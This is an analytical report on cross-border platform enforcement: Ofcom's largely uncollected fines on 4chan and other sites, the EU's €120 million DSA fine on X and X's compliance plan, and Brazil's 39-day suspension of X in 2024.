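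Byrne emphasises the constitutional obstacle and writes that 4chan's arguments about it are correct. The court was more careful and made its remark conditional on 4chan being right. 4chan may also be right about some of the breaches and not others, because it is easier to argue that the First Amendment protects a message board from orders about what it shows than from orders to disclose its revenue.

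The rule about penal judgments looks like the bigger problem for Ofcom because it could cover every fine. Ofcom imposes fines to punish and deter, and the money goes to the Treasury rather than compensating anyone. Ofcom could reply that these are civil penalties, and the court said only that American judges are "not necessarily required" to enforce penal judgments, but Ofcom would still have the harder case to make.

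Ofcom may be sensible not to go to court in America. If it lost, every other American company it had fined could cite the decision. Byrne says Ofcom's appearance there would be a gift to 4chan.

Besides dealing with American law, Ofcom may have to find someone to serve papers on before it can argue about the law at all. In December 2025 it fined the pornography company AVS Group £1 million. The firm behind AVS's sites uses an address in Belize that many companies share without having offices there, according to Lewis Silkin (2025), a law firm summarising a BBC report. The BBC asked whether AVS knew about the fine.

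### Why Ofcom has not asked a court to block anyone

Ofcom's stronger tool is a business disruption measure, but Ofcom appears never to have applied for one. It came closest with a suicide forum, the first service it investigated under the Act. The Molly Rose Foundation, a suicide prevention charity, has linked the forum to more than 130 deaths in Britain.

Ofcom opened that investigation on 9 April 2025. On 1 July the forum blocked visitors with British internet addresses, but its landing page promoted ways around the block until Ofcom objected. In November the charity Samaritans found that people in Britain could reach the forum through a mirror site, a copy at a different web address. Ofcom confirmed this and later found that registered British users could also still log in without a VPN. On 13 May 2026 Ofcom fined the provider £950,000, gave it until 28 May to comply and said it was preparing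 a court application in case the provider did not (Ofcom's *Investigation into an online suicide discussion forum and its compliance with duties* (2025)).

The forum then closed the login gap, so Ofcom no longer had the continuing breach it needed for an order. Ofcom (2026) concluded in July that the forum had done as much as British law could require. A few registered users could still get in for technical reasons, as could anyone with a VPN, but Ofcom could not identify a further step that would affect only users in Britain. It considered asking for a conditional order, which would take effect automatically if the block came down, but found that the Act does not provide for one. The US-based provider had not paid its fine by the 12 June deadline.

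Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK watchdog's online suicide forum enforcement hits jurisdictional limits* that campaigners condemned the outcome. Their reaction is understandable, since the forum itself had pinned or reposted some of the guides to suicide methods and faced no further action. But the threat of a court order probably had some effect. The forum left the login gap open for months and closed it only after Ofcom fined it and said it was preparing to go to court. The forum didn't pay the fine, so the prospect of a court-ordered block is the likelier reason, although Ofcom's evidence cannot establish which of the two prompted the change.

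Ofcom also got some of what a court order would have given it, without going to court. Major search engines removed their links to the forum after the investigation. Net neutrality guidance generally discourages internet providers from treating some traffic differently, but on the day Ofcom announced its conclusion, it wrote to providers to confirm that the guidance does not stop them from including suicide material in their content filters. These steps are voluntary, but they reach people a geoblock may miss.

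4chan is in some ways a stronger candidate for an order than the forum was, because it has not blocked British visitors and so its breach is continuing. Ofcom would still have to satisfy a court about the risk of harm, and to get the site blocked it would also have to show that cutting off 4chan's advertisers and payment firms is not enough. An interim order is meant to be quicker, but Griffiths says it requires about as much evidence in practice as a full one.

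Ofcom has not explained why it has made no application against 4chan. It may consider pornography on a message board a less urgent risk than the forum, or want to avoid a public fight over free speech. But it has asked for powers that are easier to use. Besides the changes to disruption orders already described, Griffiths suggested that Parliament might let Ofcom itself order a service to take urgent interim steps. A court would still decide on any block, so Byrne overstates the proposals in calling them "more or less unilateral censorship powers". But the court could grant an interim block when Ofcom had grounds to suspect a breach, a much lower standard than today's.

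A fine also rules out prosecution. Under the Act, nobody can bring criminal proceedings once Ofcom has imposed a financial penalty or obtained a disruption order, according to SCL's *Ofcom provisionally finds suicide forum in breach of Online Safety Act*, a note from a society of technology lawyers. This made no difference in the forum's case, because Ofcom says the forum's breaches could not lead to prosecution. But in a case involving the children's safety duties that carry criminal liability, Ofcom could lose the chance of a prosecution by imposing a fine that it never collects.

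### What happened to the other services

Ofcom had issued 31 fines by early October 2026, nearly twice the 16 it had issued, to six companies, by March. Companies abroad owe most of the money. Another Ofcom reply, headed *Freedom of Information request* (2026), shows that by the end of June Ofcom had fined nine companies that were outside Britain or did not say where they were, for a total of £6.1 million. In that reply, dated August, Ofcom said the law prevented it from disclosing how much it had received. Seven weeks later Griffiths told the House of Lords that the total received was £135,000.

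Ofcom's chief executive gave MPs a rough breakdown on 20 October. As quoted in Tsai (2026), in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case*, the political website Guido Fawkes reported that nine fines remained unpaid, that four of the sites had geoblocked Britain and that three were still running unchanged. Guido Fawkes wrote of eleven fines, but Griffiths's letter shows that eleven is the number of companies. The report does not explain what the other two of the nine did, though they may have added age checks without paying.

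Youngtek Solutions, which runs four pornography sites, lacked proper age checks from 25 July to 22 September 2025 but has since introduced them, according to Ofcom (2026). Ofcom fined it £600,000 in May 2026. Only two companies had paid their fines by October, and they paid £135,000 in total, so Youngtek had added age checks but not paid, unless its fine was reduced. The same reasoning applies to the other large fines below.

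| Service | Total fixed fines | What the service did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Youngtek's four pornography sites | £600,000 | Added age checks, months before the fine |
| Fapello (pornography) | £630,000 | Blocked Britain |
| Xgroovy (pornography) | £730,000 | Added age checks and blocked British addresses |
| Suicide forum | £950,000 | Blocked Britain, closing gaps after Ofcom intervened |
| 4chan | £540,000 | No change |

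Ofcom (2026) announced the Fapello fine in July. MLex's *Porn site operator fined £730,000 by UK regulator over age checks* (2026) reports that the Xgroovy fine followed in September, for a lack of age checks between July and November 2025 and for ignoring an information request. Xgroovy's payment may barely have been due when Griffiths wrote his letter, so its nonpayment is less informative than Youngtek's.

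The table omits the largest fine, £1.35 million, which Ofcom (2026) imposed on the pornography company 8579 LLC in February 2026 for having no age checks. Ofcom also fined the company £50,000 for not answering an information request and ordered it to introduce checks immediately. In June, Ofcom (2026) fined First Time Videos only £80,000, after taking its size and turnover into account. A fine of that size could be among those paid, but Ofcom has not said who paid.

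Ofcom has also changed services' behaviour without fining them. In 2025 it looked into file-sharing services that people were using to distribute child sexual abuse material. Ofcom (2025) reports that two of them, 1Fichier and Gofile, installed software that compares uploaded files with known abuse images, and four others blocked British visitors. It was still investigating two more. Both responses may have much the same effect for people in Britain, but only the software makes the material harder to share in other countries.

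Companies rarely pay their fines, but the prospect of a penalty may matter more than the penalty itself. Youngtek added age checks eight months before its fine, and the file-sharing services acted while Ofcom was investigating. Ofcom mostly fines companies that have already failed to cooperate, so those companies are bound to look less compliant than the rest. A figure from Byrne is consistent with this, although he offers it as evidence of British overreach. He says that Ofcom has sent orders to about 200 American platforms and that only four, all of them his clients, refused. The others didn't necessarily comply, though, and Byrne may not know what they did.

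Meta, TikTok and X, which all have far more to lose in Britain than 4chan does, challenged Ofcom's information notices in the British courts. They lost because they had not shown that answering would be disproportionately burdensome (Law360's *Meta, X, TikTok Lose Fight Over Ofcom Data Demands*).

*Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?*, a post on Smith's internet law blog (2026), reports that supporters of the Act nonetheless call its enforcement a paper tiger. Ofcom replies that it has to consult, gather robust evidence and let companies respond before it can act. Smith considers this unavoidable when a regulator has such wide powers, since the safeguards that slow Ofcom down also protect the companies and their users. The suicide forum case supports both views, because Ofcom needed over a year to reach a decision, but much of the later delay came from the forum opening and closing gaps in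 its block.

### Why refusing makes sense for 4chan

Under the decision rule set out earlier, a company gains by defying a regulator when the cost of complying, C, exceeds (p × F) + (q × V). For 4chan, the fine, F, is at most £594,000, and p, the chance that Ofcom collects it, is very small. Outsiders don't know V, the value of its British audience, because 4chan refused to disclose its revenue. British users make up 7% of its total, so they are probably worth roughly 7% of its income. For now, q, the chance of a court-ordered block, also looks modest because Ofcom has never applied for one.

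4chan could comply by adding age checks and doing its paperwork, or it could block British visitors itself. Blocking them would need hardly any engineering but would cost 4chan its British audience, so for that option C is roughly equal to V. With V in place of C, the rule becomes

(1 − q) × V > p × F

Refusing is better for 4chan than geoblocking if the value of its British audience, multiplied by the chance that a court doesn't block the site anyway, is more than the expected fine. Suppose, using invented figures, that the audience is worth £100,000 and the chance of a block is one in two. The discounted value is then £50,000, so 4chan does better by refusing unless Ofcom has more than about an 8% chance of collecting the full £594,000. The American court's remarks suggest the real chance is lower.

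It is harder to explain why so many other services gave in, since Ofcom has little chance of collecting fines from most of them either. Some may place little value on British visitors. A pornography company may depend on card firms and advertisers under British courts' jurisdiction, or its owners may want to visit Britain without owing its government money. None of the companies has given its reasons, so these are guesses.

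4chan is also unusual in that its side might welcome a larger fine. Byrne says the lawyers who opposed Ofcom worked for free, and he is campaigning for an American law that would let companies sue foreign regulators. Each new British fine gives him another example to use in that campaign.

A credible threat of blocking would change 4chan's incentives more than a larger fine would. As q approaches one, 4chan gains less from refusing, because it will lose its British audience either way. It might still not add age checks, but Ofcom would no longer need its cooperation, because British internet providers would carry out the block.

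## Changes made under supervision: X in the European Union and Britain

4chan has nothing in Britain for Ofcom to seize. X has a subsidiary in Dublin and reported almost 95 million monthly users in the EU in 2025, so it cannot ignore a European fine as easily as 4chan can ignore a British one. The European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, and X paid within four months. Changing the service has taken longer. X has relabelled its checkmarks in Europe, but it has until January 2027 to fix its advertising archive and give researchers proper access to its data.

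### How a DSA case proceeds

The DSA began to apply to X on 28 August 2023, four months after the Commission designated it a very large online platform. The Commission sent X a first formal request for information that October and opened proceedings over a suspected breach on 18 December. On 12 July 2024 it issued preliminary findings, which set out the alleged breaches and the evidence so that a company can respond before the Commission decides.

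X replied on 26 September 2024, after two extensions and five days in which its outside lawyers read the case file at the Commission. The decision followed more than fourteen months later. This chronology comes from the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025), which the Commission had not published when a committee of the US House of Representatives released it in January 2026. The extensions added about seven weeks, so X was not mainly responsible for the two years the case took. In February 2025 X asked for a reaction to its arguments, and the Commission answered only that it was still examining them.

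A non-compliance decision identifies the duties a company has broken, orders it to end the breaches and usually fines it. The next step depends on the duty. A company that breaks the ban on deceptive design, which applies to online platforms in general, must tell the Commission what it will change and then make the change by a deadline. A company that fails to keep an advertising archive or give researchers data, which are duties only for the largest services, comes under what the DSA calls enhanced supervision.

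Under enhanced supervision, the company must draw up an action plan that includes an independent audit of the results. The European Board for Digital Services, on which the national Digital Services Coordinators sit, has a month to give its opinion on the plan. The Commission then has another month to decide whether the plan is good enough, according to SCL's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (2025). The Commission must consider the Board's opinion but can overrule it.

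The Commission can impose periodic penalties if the company submits no plan, if the plan is inadequate, or if the audit shows the company has not carried it out properly.

### The three fines

The largest fine, €45 million, was for the blue checkmark. Twitter used to give the mark to well-known people after confirming who they were. In November 2022, under Musk, it began selling the mark for about $8 a month but kept the design and the word "verified". Buyers impersonated public figures and companies, including the drug maker Eli Lilly, and after two days Twitter suspended sales for a month. *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) reports the Commission's calculation that X's reviewers later spent an average of 53 to 79 seconds on each application. Users had to go through three clicks, a pop-up window and a separate help page to find out what the mark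 meant.

The Commission fined X €35 million over its advertising archive. The DSA requires the largest platforms to publish a searchable record of their advertisements, including who paid for them and whom they targeted. To search X's archive, users had to choose one country and one advertiser, which made it nearly useless for finding campaigns they did not already know about. Each report, even an empty one, took three minutes and 20 seconds to arrive because the tool made the user's browser check for updates 100 times, at two seconds a check. When a French research institute looked for the advertisements shown to a sample of French users, it found only 58% of them in the archive.

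The remaining €40 million was for obstructing researchers, who are entitled to free access to public posts if they study risks to the EU. X approved no applications before 26 January 2024 and had rejected 95.8% of applications by May 2024. It turned some researchers down only because they were based outside the EU. Its terms of service also banned scraping, the automated copying of public pages, so rejected applicants' only permitted alternative was to pay for commercial access.

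The DSA caps each of these fines separately at 6% of turnover. The released text blacks out X's turnover, but the European Commission states that the three fines together, €120 million, come to no more than 6% of the 2024 turnover of X Holdings, a parent company of X. X Holdings must therefore have had a turnover of at least €2 billion. The Commission could then have fined X at least €120 million for each breach, or €360 million in all, so the actual total was at most a third of the legal maximum.

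It was probably much less than a third. The Commission considers the relevant turnover to include all of Musk's businesses, and expects the total to be far larger than X's alone, but X did not supply the figure when asked. The Record's *Musk and X launch legal appeal against EU's record €120 million fine* put Musk's fortune at about $490 billion when the Commission imposed the fine, so the fine was about 0.03% of his wealth. The Commission counted the newness of the law in X's favour, which is a fair reason for restraint in a first case but will not apply in a second.

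### Who has to pay

The DSA imposes its duties on the "provider" of a service but does not define the word. X argued that its only provider in the EU was its Irish subsidiary, X Internet Unlimited Company, because the Commission had addressed the designation to that company alone.

The Commission rejected this using the concept of a single economic unit from EU competition law. Several companies, and even the person who controls them, can count as one provider if a subsidiary does not decide its own conduct. A parent that owns all of a subsidiary is presumed to control it unless it proves otherwise. For Musk, the Commission relied partly on his own posts announcing the paid checkmark and defending charging for access to data.

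The Commission concluded that the provider consisted of the Irish company, X Holdings, X.AI Holdings and Musk himself. X.AI Holdings is the parent of Musk's AI company, xAI, and became X's ultimate parent in March 2025. All four are jointly and severally liable, so the Commission can demand the full €120 million from any one of them. In 2024 it had treated every company Musk controls, including the rocket maker SpaceX, as part of the provider. The final decision fines only the companies above X in the chain of ownership, and Musk.

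Defining the provider broadly makes practical sense. An Irish subsidiary cannot redesign X by itself, and an owner could leave it with little money. A broad definition would also make it harder for companies to escape their duties through a merger, as X tried to do in Australia. The legal argument is weaker, because competition law uses the term "undertaking", which the courts have interpreted broadly for decades, whereas the DSA mostly uses "provider".

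On 16 February 2026, Musk and the companies filed three appeals against the fine, according to heise online's *Elon Musk's X takes action against EU million-euro fine for DSA violations*. The Irish company and X Holdings brought one together, and X.AI Holdings and Musk each brought their own. The appeals went to the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, where the US government has asked to intervene. X says the investigation was superficial and biased.

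X.AI Holdings has defences that the others lack. In EUR-Lex's *Action brought on 16 February 2026* (2026), it says that it never received a designation decision or notice of the Commission's objections, and that the fine covers a period before it existed. The complaint about notification looks arguable, because the Commission had sent its preliminary findings to the Irish company, X Holdings and Musk eight months before X.AI Holdings became the parent. But if X.AI Holdings won on that point alone, the other three would still owe the whole fine.

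Musk probably appealed separately because he is personally liable for the full amount and because a ruling that he counts as X's provider could expose him to fines in later cases. Before the decision, he did not respond to the preliminary findings or ask to see the file.

An appeal does not postpone the fine. The companies had three months to make a provisional payment or provide a financial guarantee, after which interest would accrue. X chose to pay, a Commission spokesman confirmed in March (TechCentral.ie's *X pays €120m fine to Europe over Digital Services Act violation* (2026)). Paying was not an admission, since X would get the money back if it won its appeal. The Commission still collected its fine in full, which Ofcom has rarely done with its own fines.

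### A new label for the checkmark

X had 90 working days to end the checkmark breach. It had submitted its proposals by 12 March 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's X to Alter Verification System in Europe, Commission Says* (2026). By July it had replaced the word "verified" with "premium", AFP reported in The Star's *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (2026).

On its help page, X attributes the new wording to the Commission's decision and tells readers, "Spoiler: It's business as usual." The change covers only the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). Subscribers there can still buy the same blue mark without proving who they are, though they need a confirmed phone number and an account that does not look deceptive.

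The Commission had wanted X to stop calling users verified without reliably verifying them, explain the mark more prominently in the interface, stop promoting marked accounts in a misleading way, and tell users about the changes. X has clearly made the first of these changes. It has also told users about the new label, though in a sarcastic note. The help page now explains plainly that the mark does not mean X has checked anyone's identity, but users already had to look on a help page for the explanation.

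The promotion of marked accounts is harder to judge. X still sells subscribers higher placement for their replies, with a bigger boost in the more expensive tiers. It could argue that this is no longer misleading because the word "premium" shows that the account holder paid, which is reasonable if readers notice the word. But the Commission based its case on what people had learned to associate with the blue mark over many years, on Twitter and other platforms, and a new word may do little to change that. The Commission used a survey of users in its original case and could run another to check whether the association has changed.

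X's change to the checkmark falls far short of what Matthias Kettemann, a German media law scholar, described in March. He said in Leibniz-HBI's *EU Proceedings Against X* that X had reportedly agreed to change the checkmark so that people could no longer buy it "just like that". Because the checkmark falls outside enhanced supervision, X did not have to submit its remedy to the Board or commit to an audit of it. When the Commission accepted X's action plan for the other two breaches, it did not say whether the new label had ended the checkmark breach.

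### The plan for advertising and research data

X had until 28 April to submit its action plan. *X sees delay to deadline for EU regulators' opinion* (Brandstätter, 2026) reports that the Board received extra time, until mid-June, after discussions between X and the Commission. On 15 June the Board found X's proposed changes partially adequate, but it considered the audit arrangements, and therefore the whole plan, insufficient.

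The Commission accepted the plan anyway on 15 July. It said in *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) that it had carefully considered the Board's opinion and had "clarified several points" for X to take into account. X has six months, until mid-January 2027, to carry out the plan and must then submit the audit.

| Breach | Fine | What X promised or did | Position in early December 2026 |
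| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blue checkmark | €45 million | Replaced "verified" with "premium" in the European Economic Area | Label changed; paid reply priority remains |
| Advertising archive | €35 million | Better search, faster responses, more information on each advertisement, automated access | Due by mid-January 2027, then an audit |
| Researchers' access to data | €40 million | Faster screening of applications, free access, no contractual ban on scraping by eligible researchers | Due by mid-January 2027, then an audit |

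The Board's objection matters because the audit is the main way outsiders will learn whether X has kept these promises. Platforms choose and pay their own auditors under the DSA. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) reviewed the first nineteen annual audit reports on how platforms assess and reduce risks, and found that auditors had mostly checked whether the right procedures and documents existed. An auditor taking that approach could confirm that X has a form for researchers without checking how many researchers it turns away.

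There are two reasons to expect more from this audit. First, X's auditors have been willing to criticise the company, which was the only one to receive negative opinions in that first round. Second, X's promises about advertising and data are easier to test than a general duty to reduce risk. An auditor can time a search, compare the archive with a sample of advertisements that users saw, and count how many research applications X approves. X has agreed to carry out any recommendations in the audit.

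The Commission could instead have rejected the plan and imposed periodic penalties. It may have preferred an imperfect plan in July to several more months of negotiation, or wanted to avoid another clash with Washington. Because it accepted an audit that the national regulators considered too weak, it has to compensate with its own monitoring.

### Faster reviews in Britain

Ofcom got X to make commitments much more quickly and without fining it. In December 2025 Ofcom began checking how the largest social networks respond to reports of illegal hate and terror content. Organisations that monitor antisemitism, anti-Muslim hatred and terrorism sent it examples, and some complained that they could not tell whether X was acting on their reports. On 15 May 2026 Ofcom (2026) accepted public commitments from X.

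X promised to review content reported through its British reporting tool within 24 hours on average, measured over three months, and to review at least 85% of it within 48 hours. If X found that a banned terrorist organisation ran an account reported for illegal terrorist content, it would block British users from that account. X also agreed to consult experts about its reporting systems and to send Ofcom performance data every quarter for a year.

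These targets leave some room for slow reviews. If X reviewed 85% of reports in ten hours each, the other 15% could take an average of more than four days, and X would still meet both targets. More importantly, the targets cover only how fast X reviews reports, so X could meet them while leaving every post up. The commitments also appear to be voluntary, so if X missed one, Ofcom would probably still have to prove that X breached its duties under Britain's Online Safety Act.

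X submitted its first quarterly report, and Ofcom announced the results on 14 October. The company's own figures showed that it had met its review targets, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). But Ofcom was still concerned about how effectively X was removing illegal content. X may be judging too many reported posts lawful or acting slowly after reviewing them, and its targets would not reveal either problem.

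Ofcom has a stronger way to press X on removal, because the investigation it opened in January over X's chatbot Grok now covers how the platform handles illegal content and complaints. It has already led to one substantive change. After Ofcom found that some users could see pornography on X without verifying their age, X changed its systems to block it for them.

### Concession or delay

These events can be read as X yielding. It paid the EU's largest online safety fine in full, changed a feature that Musk had promoted, and agreed to let eligible researchers scrape its public pages. In Britain it now reviews reports faster. Kettemann called the checkmark proposal a concession by Musk and the fine a turning point for the DSA.

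The other reading is that X gained time by complying procedurally. It has appealed against the whole decision, kept selling the checkmark, and promised most of the difficult changes for 2027. When the six months end, researchers will have gone more than 40 months without the access the DSA entitles them to, a period that included the 2024 European elections. Kettemann points out that TikTok cooperated earlier and so avoided a fine. X kept its restrictions for much longer, in exchange for a fine it could easily afford.

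The Commission was partly responsible for that delay, since it took 27 months from the date the rules took effect to reach a decision. X then acted when it faced a deadline backed by a credible penalty. On a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum periodic penalty is about €274,000 a day, or €100 million a year. Keeping the word "verified" in Europe was hardly worth that much. Changing one word while continuing to sell the subscription looks like the smallest concession that might satisfy the Commission, so the second reading fits the checkmark case better.

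Access to research data will be a better test of whether X has yielded, because outsiders with real access could document hate speech or manipulation on the platform. Fabbri argues that large platforms probably fear this kind of exposure more than fines. If X approves most eligible applicants in 2027, it will have made a substantial concession, though it could still withdraw that access later if it wins its appeal.

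## Suspending a whole platform: X in Brazil

X eventually did everything Brazil's Supreme Court demanded, whereas in the European Union it paid its fine and changed one word on its checkmarks. Justice Alexandre de Moraes suspended the whole service in Brazil on 30 August 2024. By the time he let it return on 8 October, X had blocked the accounts he specified, named a local legal representative and paid R$28.6 million (about US$5.2 million).

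### From account bans to a nationwide block

Moraes oversees investigations into an attempted coup and into networks of supporters of the former president Jair Bolsonaro, which the court calls "digital militias". *Brazil lifts ban on Elon Musk's X* (Sahmkow, 2024) traces his conflict with the company to the 2022 election, which Bolsonaro lost. The conflict worsened after Bolsonaro's supporters attacked government buildings in Brasília the following January. Moraes ordered platforms to block whole accounts, often through sealed decisions, and X usually obeyed. The company has said it blocked 223 accounts on Brazilian court orders from 2020 onwards, according to Global Voices' *Brazil's Supreme Court lifts suspension of X after Musk backs down*.

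Musk announced in April 2024 that X would stop complying. Moraes responded by opening an inquiry into whether Musk had obstructed justice and incited crime. On 7 August he gave X two hours to block several more accounts, as A Gazeta do Acre's *Primeira Turma do STF tem unanimidade para suspensão do X no Brasil* (2024) reports. X refused, and Moraes imposed daily fines.

On 17 August X said it was closing its Brazilian office because Moraes had threatened its representative there with arrest. Moraes (2024) called the closure fraudulent and said it was meant to let X keep disobeying the court with nobody in Brazil to answer for it. He pointed out that X had announced it a day after a panel of the court rejected the company's appeal in an almost identical case.

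Moraes then gave Musk and the company 24 hours to name a new representative. The Supreme Court (STF) served the summons by posting it on X, a method that a later legal challenge called unprecedented (STF, *ADPF 1190 / DF*, 2024). The deadline passed on the evening of 29 August, and X said publicly that it would not comply.

The next day Moraes suspended X until it obeyed every outstanding order in the case, paid its fines and named a representative. A panel of five justices, including Moraes, unanimously confirmed the suspension on 2 September.

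### How the block worked

Moraes gave the head of Anatel, Brazil's telecoms regulator, 24 hours to put the suspension into effect. Anatel doesn't run any networks, so it had to pass the order on to the many companies that do. When Moraes suspended Rumble the following year, Anatel notified more than 20,000 providers, according to *Four key points to understanding Trump’s war against a Brazilian judge* (Viana, 2025).

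Operators blocked X in two main ways, which volunteers' tests recorded on more than 25 networks (Yachmeneva, *Brazil blocked Twitter/X*). Some dropped all traffic to X's IP addresses, so connections timed out. Others interfered with the directory that translates names such as twitter.com into those addresses, so users' devices received a reply that the site did not exist.

Moraes's original order also required Apple and Google to remove X and VPN apps from their Brazilian app stores within five days. He set this part aside the same day to spare other companies possibly unnecessary disruption, and the panel confirmed the order without it. Some later accounts still list the app stores among the means of enforcement.

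He kept a fine of R$50,000 a day, about US$9,000, for any person or company that used a VPN or similar method to reach X during the suspension.

Starlink, the satellite internet provider owned by Musk's rocket company SpaceX, was the one conspicuous holdout. Anatel's president said that weekend that Starlink would not carry out the block. Starlink had about 150,000 Brazilian subscribers that spring, so few people would have kept access to X through it, but an open refusal by a licensed operator would have embarrassed the court. Starlink blocked X a few days later, while protesting that the court's treatment of Starlink was illegal.

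### The seized money and the return through Cloudflare

Starlink had its own grievance, because Moraes had made it jointly liable for X's fines. The two companies' Brazilian bank accounts were frozen from 29 August, the day before the suspension. On 11 September, Moraes ordered R$18.35 million transferred from them to the treasury. R$7.28 million came from X's accounts and R$11.07 million from Starlink's, according to Congresso em Foco's *Rede social X foi suspensa pelo ministro Alexandre de Moraes*. Starlink therefore paid 60% of the total, presumably because X had too little money in Brazil.

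Once the banks had made the transfer, Moraes released both companies' accounts, vehicles and property, as JURIST's *Brazil justice unblocks X and Starlink bank accounts* (2024) reports. The suspension stayed in place because X had still not named a representative.

On 18 September X became available again to many Brazilians after it began routing its traffic through Cloudflare, which relays traffic for many websites. This gave X new addresses that operators were not blocking and could not simply block without risking other Cloudflare customers' sites. X called its return inadvertent. Anatel said that X had acted deliberately, and arranged with Cloudflare and the operators to restore the block (La Página's *La agencia de telecomunicaciones de Brasil dijo que X incumplió la orden*). X had an obvious interest in the change of supplier, though there may also have been an innocent reason for it.

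Moraes answered on 19 September by fining X R$5 million for each day it evaded the suspension. He also told Anatel to block the routes through Cloudflare and two similar companies, Fastly and EdgeUno, according to JURIST's *Brazil Supreme Court fines X over noncompliance with suspension order*.

X gave in the next day and named the lawyer Rachel de Oliveira Villa Nova Conceição as its representative. It also gave the court evidence that it had blocked nine accounts (PPC Land's *Brazil's Supreme Court lifts 39-day ban on X* (2024)). Moraes replied on 27 September that X still had to prove it had paid its fines. X deposited R$28.6 million on 4 October but sent it to the wrong bank account. JURIST's *Brazil supreme court rules fine must reach correct account* (2024) reports that the court made X wait until the money reached the right one.

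X deposited the full R$28.6 million at once, covering R$18.3 million in earlier fines, R$10 million for the return in September (two days at the new rate) and R$300,000 charged to the representative. The treasury had already taken almost exactly R$18.3 million from X and Starlink, so X seems to have paid the earlier fines again. It is unclear whether Starlink got its money back.

Moraes lifted the suspension on 8 October, and internet providers began restoring access the next day.

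### Which pressure moved X

Musk was facing several kinds of pressure by mid-September, and their order gives some indication of how much each one mattered.

| Pressure | Start | What X did next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Daily fines for not blocking accounts | August 2024 | Closed its Brazilian office |
| Freeze on X's and Starlink's accounts | 29 August | Refused to name a representative |
| Nationwide suspension | 30 August | Held out for nearly three weeks, then returned through Cloudflare |
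| R$5 million daily fine | 19 September | Named a representative the next day |

The early fines failed. On 30 August, Moraes wrote that he was suspending X because the fines, Starlink's liability and the summonses had all proved "totally useless". That judgement was a little hasty in Starlink's case, since its accounts had been frozen for only a day.

The freeze secured the R$18.35 million and may have helped persuade Starlink to block X. It is a weaker explanation for X's decision to comply, because Moraes had unfrozen the accounts a week before X named a representative. But the freeze had shown that he was willing to take money from Musk's more valuable company, and he could do it again.

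This may be why the R$5 million fine had such a quick effect. X had almost nothing left in Brazil to seize, so a daily fine on X alone would have been about as hard to collect as Ofcom's fines on 4chan. With Starlink liable as well, Musk could expect to lose about US$900,000 a day if X kept evading the block. But the fine applied only while X evaded the block, so X could have stopped it by staying offline, without naming a representative or paying the earlier penalties.

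Losing the Brazilian market therefore best explains why X met the remaining conditions. Brazil was X's largest market in Latin America, with about 22 million users. The R$28.6 million came to R$1.30 per user, or about 24 US cents, so paying it made commercial sense if X expected to earn at least that much from each user in the years ahead. This calculation leaves out Musk's reluctance to back down in public, which may have been strong.

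A suspension also changes how a fine works. In the decision rule set out earlier, a fine matters only in proportion to p, the chance that the authority collects it. Once Moraes made payment a condition of lifting the suspension, X had to pay to get its users back, so he no longer needed to collect anything. Ofcom has no equivalent power once a site has ended its breach.

This evidence does not clearly separate the effect of the suspension from that of the threat to Starlink. Musk faced both from the end of August, and he has not said which changed his mind.

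### Where the users went

Many Brazilians tried other networks during the suspension, though estimates of how many vary widely. Bluesky, a smaller network, said it gained 2.6 million users in the first days, 85% of them from Brazil (Biller and Ortutay (2024), in *Brazilians turn to new digital outlets after ban of Musk's X*). That is about 2.2 million people, or a tenth of X's Brazilian users. Seckin, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Bluesky*, counted nearly half a million new accounts shortly after the ban, most of them using Portuguese. They may have counted over a shorter period than Bluesky did.

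Also, not everyone who opens an account uses it. Shah (2024), in *MMM*, gives estimates of daily app use by the research firm Sensor Tower. In August, X had 11 million daily users in Brazil, Meta's rival network Threads had 5 million and Bluesky had 40,000. On the first weekend of the ban, Threads' figure rose by 59%, or roughly 3 million users. Bluesky's rose by nearly 900%, but that was only about 360,000 users. The two gains together equal less than a third of X's daily audience, and some of these people probably used Threads already.

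Another firm, Similarweb, put Bluesky's daily users in Brazil at 3.4 million on the day Moraes ordered the ban. This is hard to believe, because Bluesky had only about 6.2 million users worldwide a week earlier.

More precise data exist for academics. In *Simple contagion drives population-scale platform migration*, Quelle, Denker and colleagues (2025) matched the X accounts of 276,431 scholars to Bluesky profiles. About 7% of the 4,021 Brazilian scholars joined Bluesky within 30 days of the suspension, against 0.37% across the whole network. The ban therefore had a large effect, though most Brazilian scholars did not open a Bluesky account that month. Academics are unlikely to be typical of X users, since many use X for work and depend on contacts who would have to move too.

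Political posting on X fell by more than three-quarters in the first week of the ban but did not stop. Researchers at FGV, a Brazilian university, counted an average of 140,000 political posts a day from 82,000 active accounts that week, down from 616,000 posts a day in the month before the ban. VPN users account for some of the remaining posts, and Brazilians living abroad probably account for some more.

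Seckin and colleagues found that activity by the Brazilian group on Bluesky rose suddenly and then faded, and concluded that most of these users had probably returned to X. In the first month after the ban, X carried 482,000 political posts a day, 22% fewer than in the month before it. FGV Comunicação Rio's *Após queda no volume de postagens, debate político no X retoma* describes a recovery to the earlier level by December, helped by a bomb attack on the Supreme Court and other political news. Posting did reach that level in the busiest weeks, but the average from October to mid-December was still 15% below the average for January to August, and it might have been lower without such dramatic news.

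X therefore lost far more during the suspension than after it. Musk had more reason to give in because he could expect to recover most of the audience. But the 39-day ban also did little lasting damage to X's position in Brazil, which may make defying the court seem less risky to the next owner who considers it.

### Objections to the suspension, and the court's answers

Moraes sealed many of his orders banning accounts, so outsiders could not judge whether they were justified. X published some of the orders in protest. One of these, STF's *Decision Pet 12404*, concerns accounts that had announced a project to expose federal police officers working on Supreme Court cases. Police suspected the people involved of obstructing an investigation and inciting crime. This order is easier to defend than Musk's complaints of censorship suggest, even though X had a strong incentive to publish the ones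 that made the court look bad. But it is only one of many, and the public should not have to rely on X's selection to judge them.

The court's rules on appeals make the secrecy harder to justify. The panel held that X could not contest an account ban because only the account holder's rights were at stake. This is a fairly ordinary rule about who may sue, but when orders are sealed, it can leave no one able to challenge a ban effectively, since a user who has not seen the court's reasons will struggle to answer them. Moraes did unseal the order suspending X.

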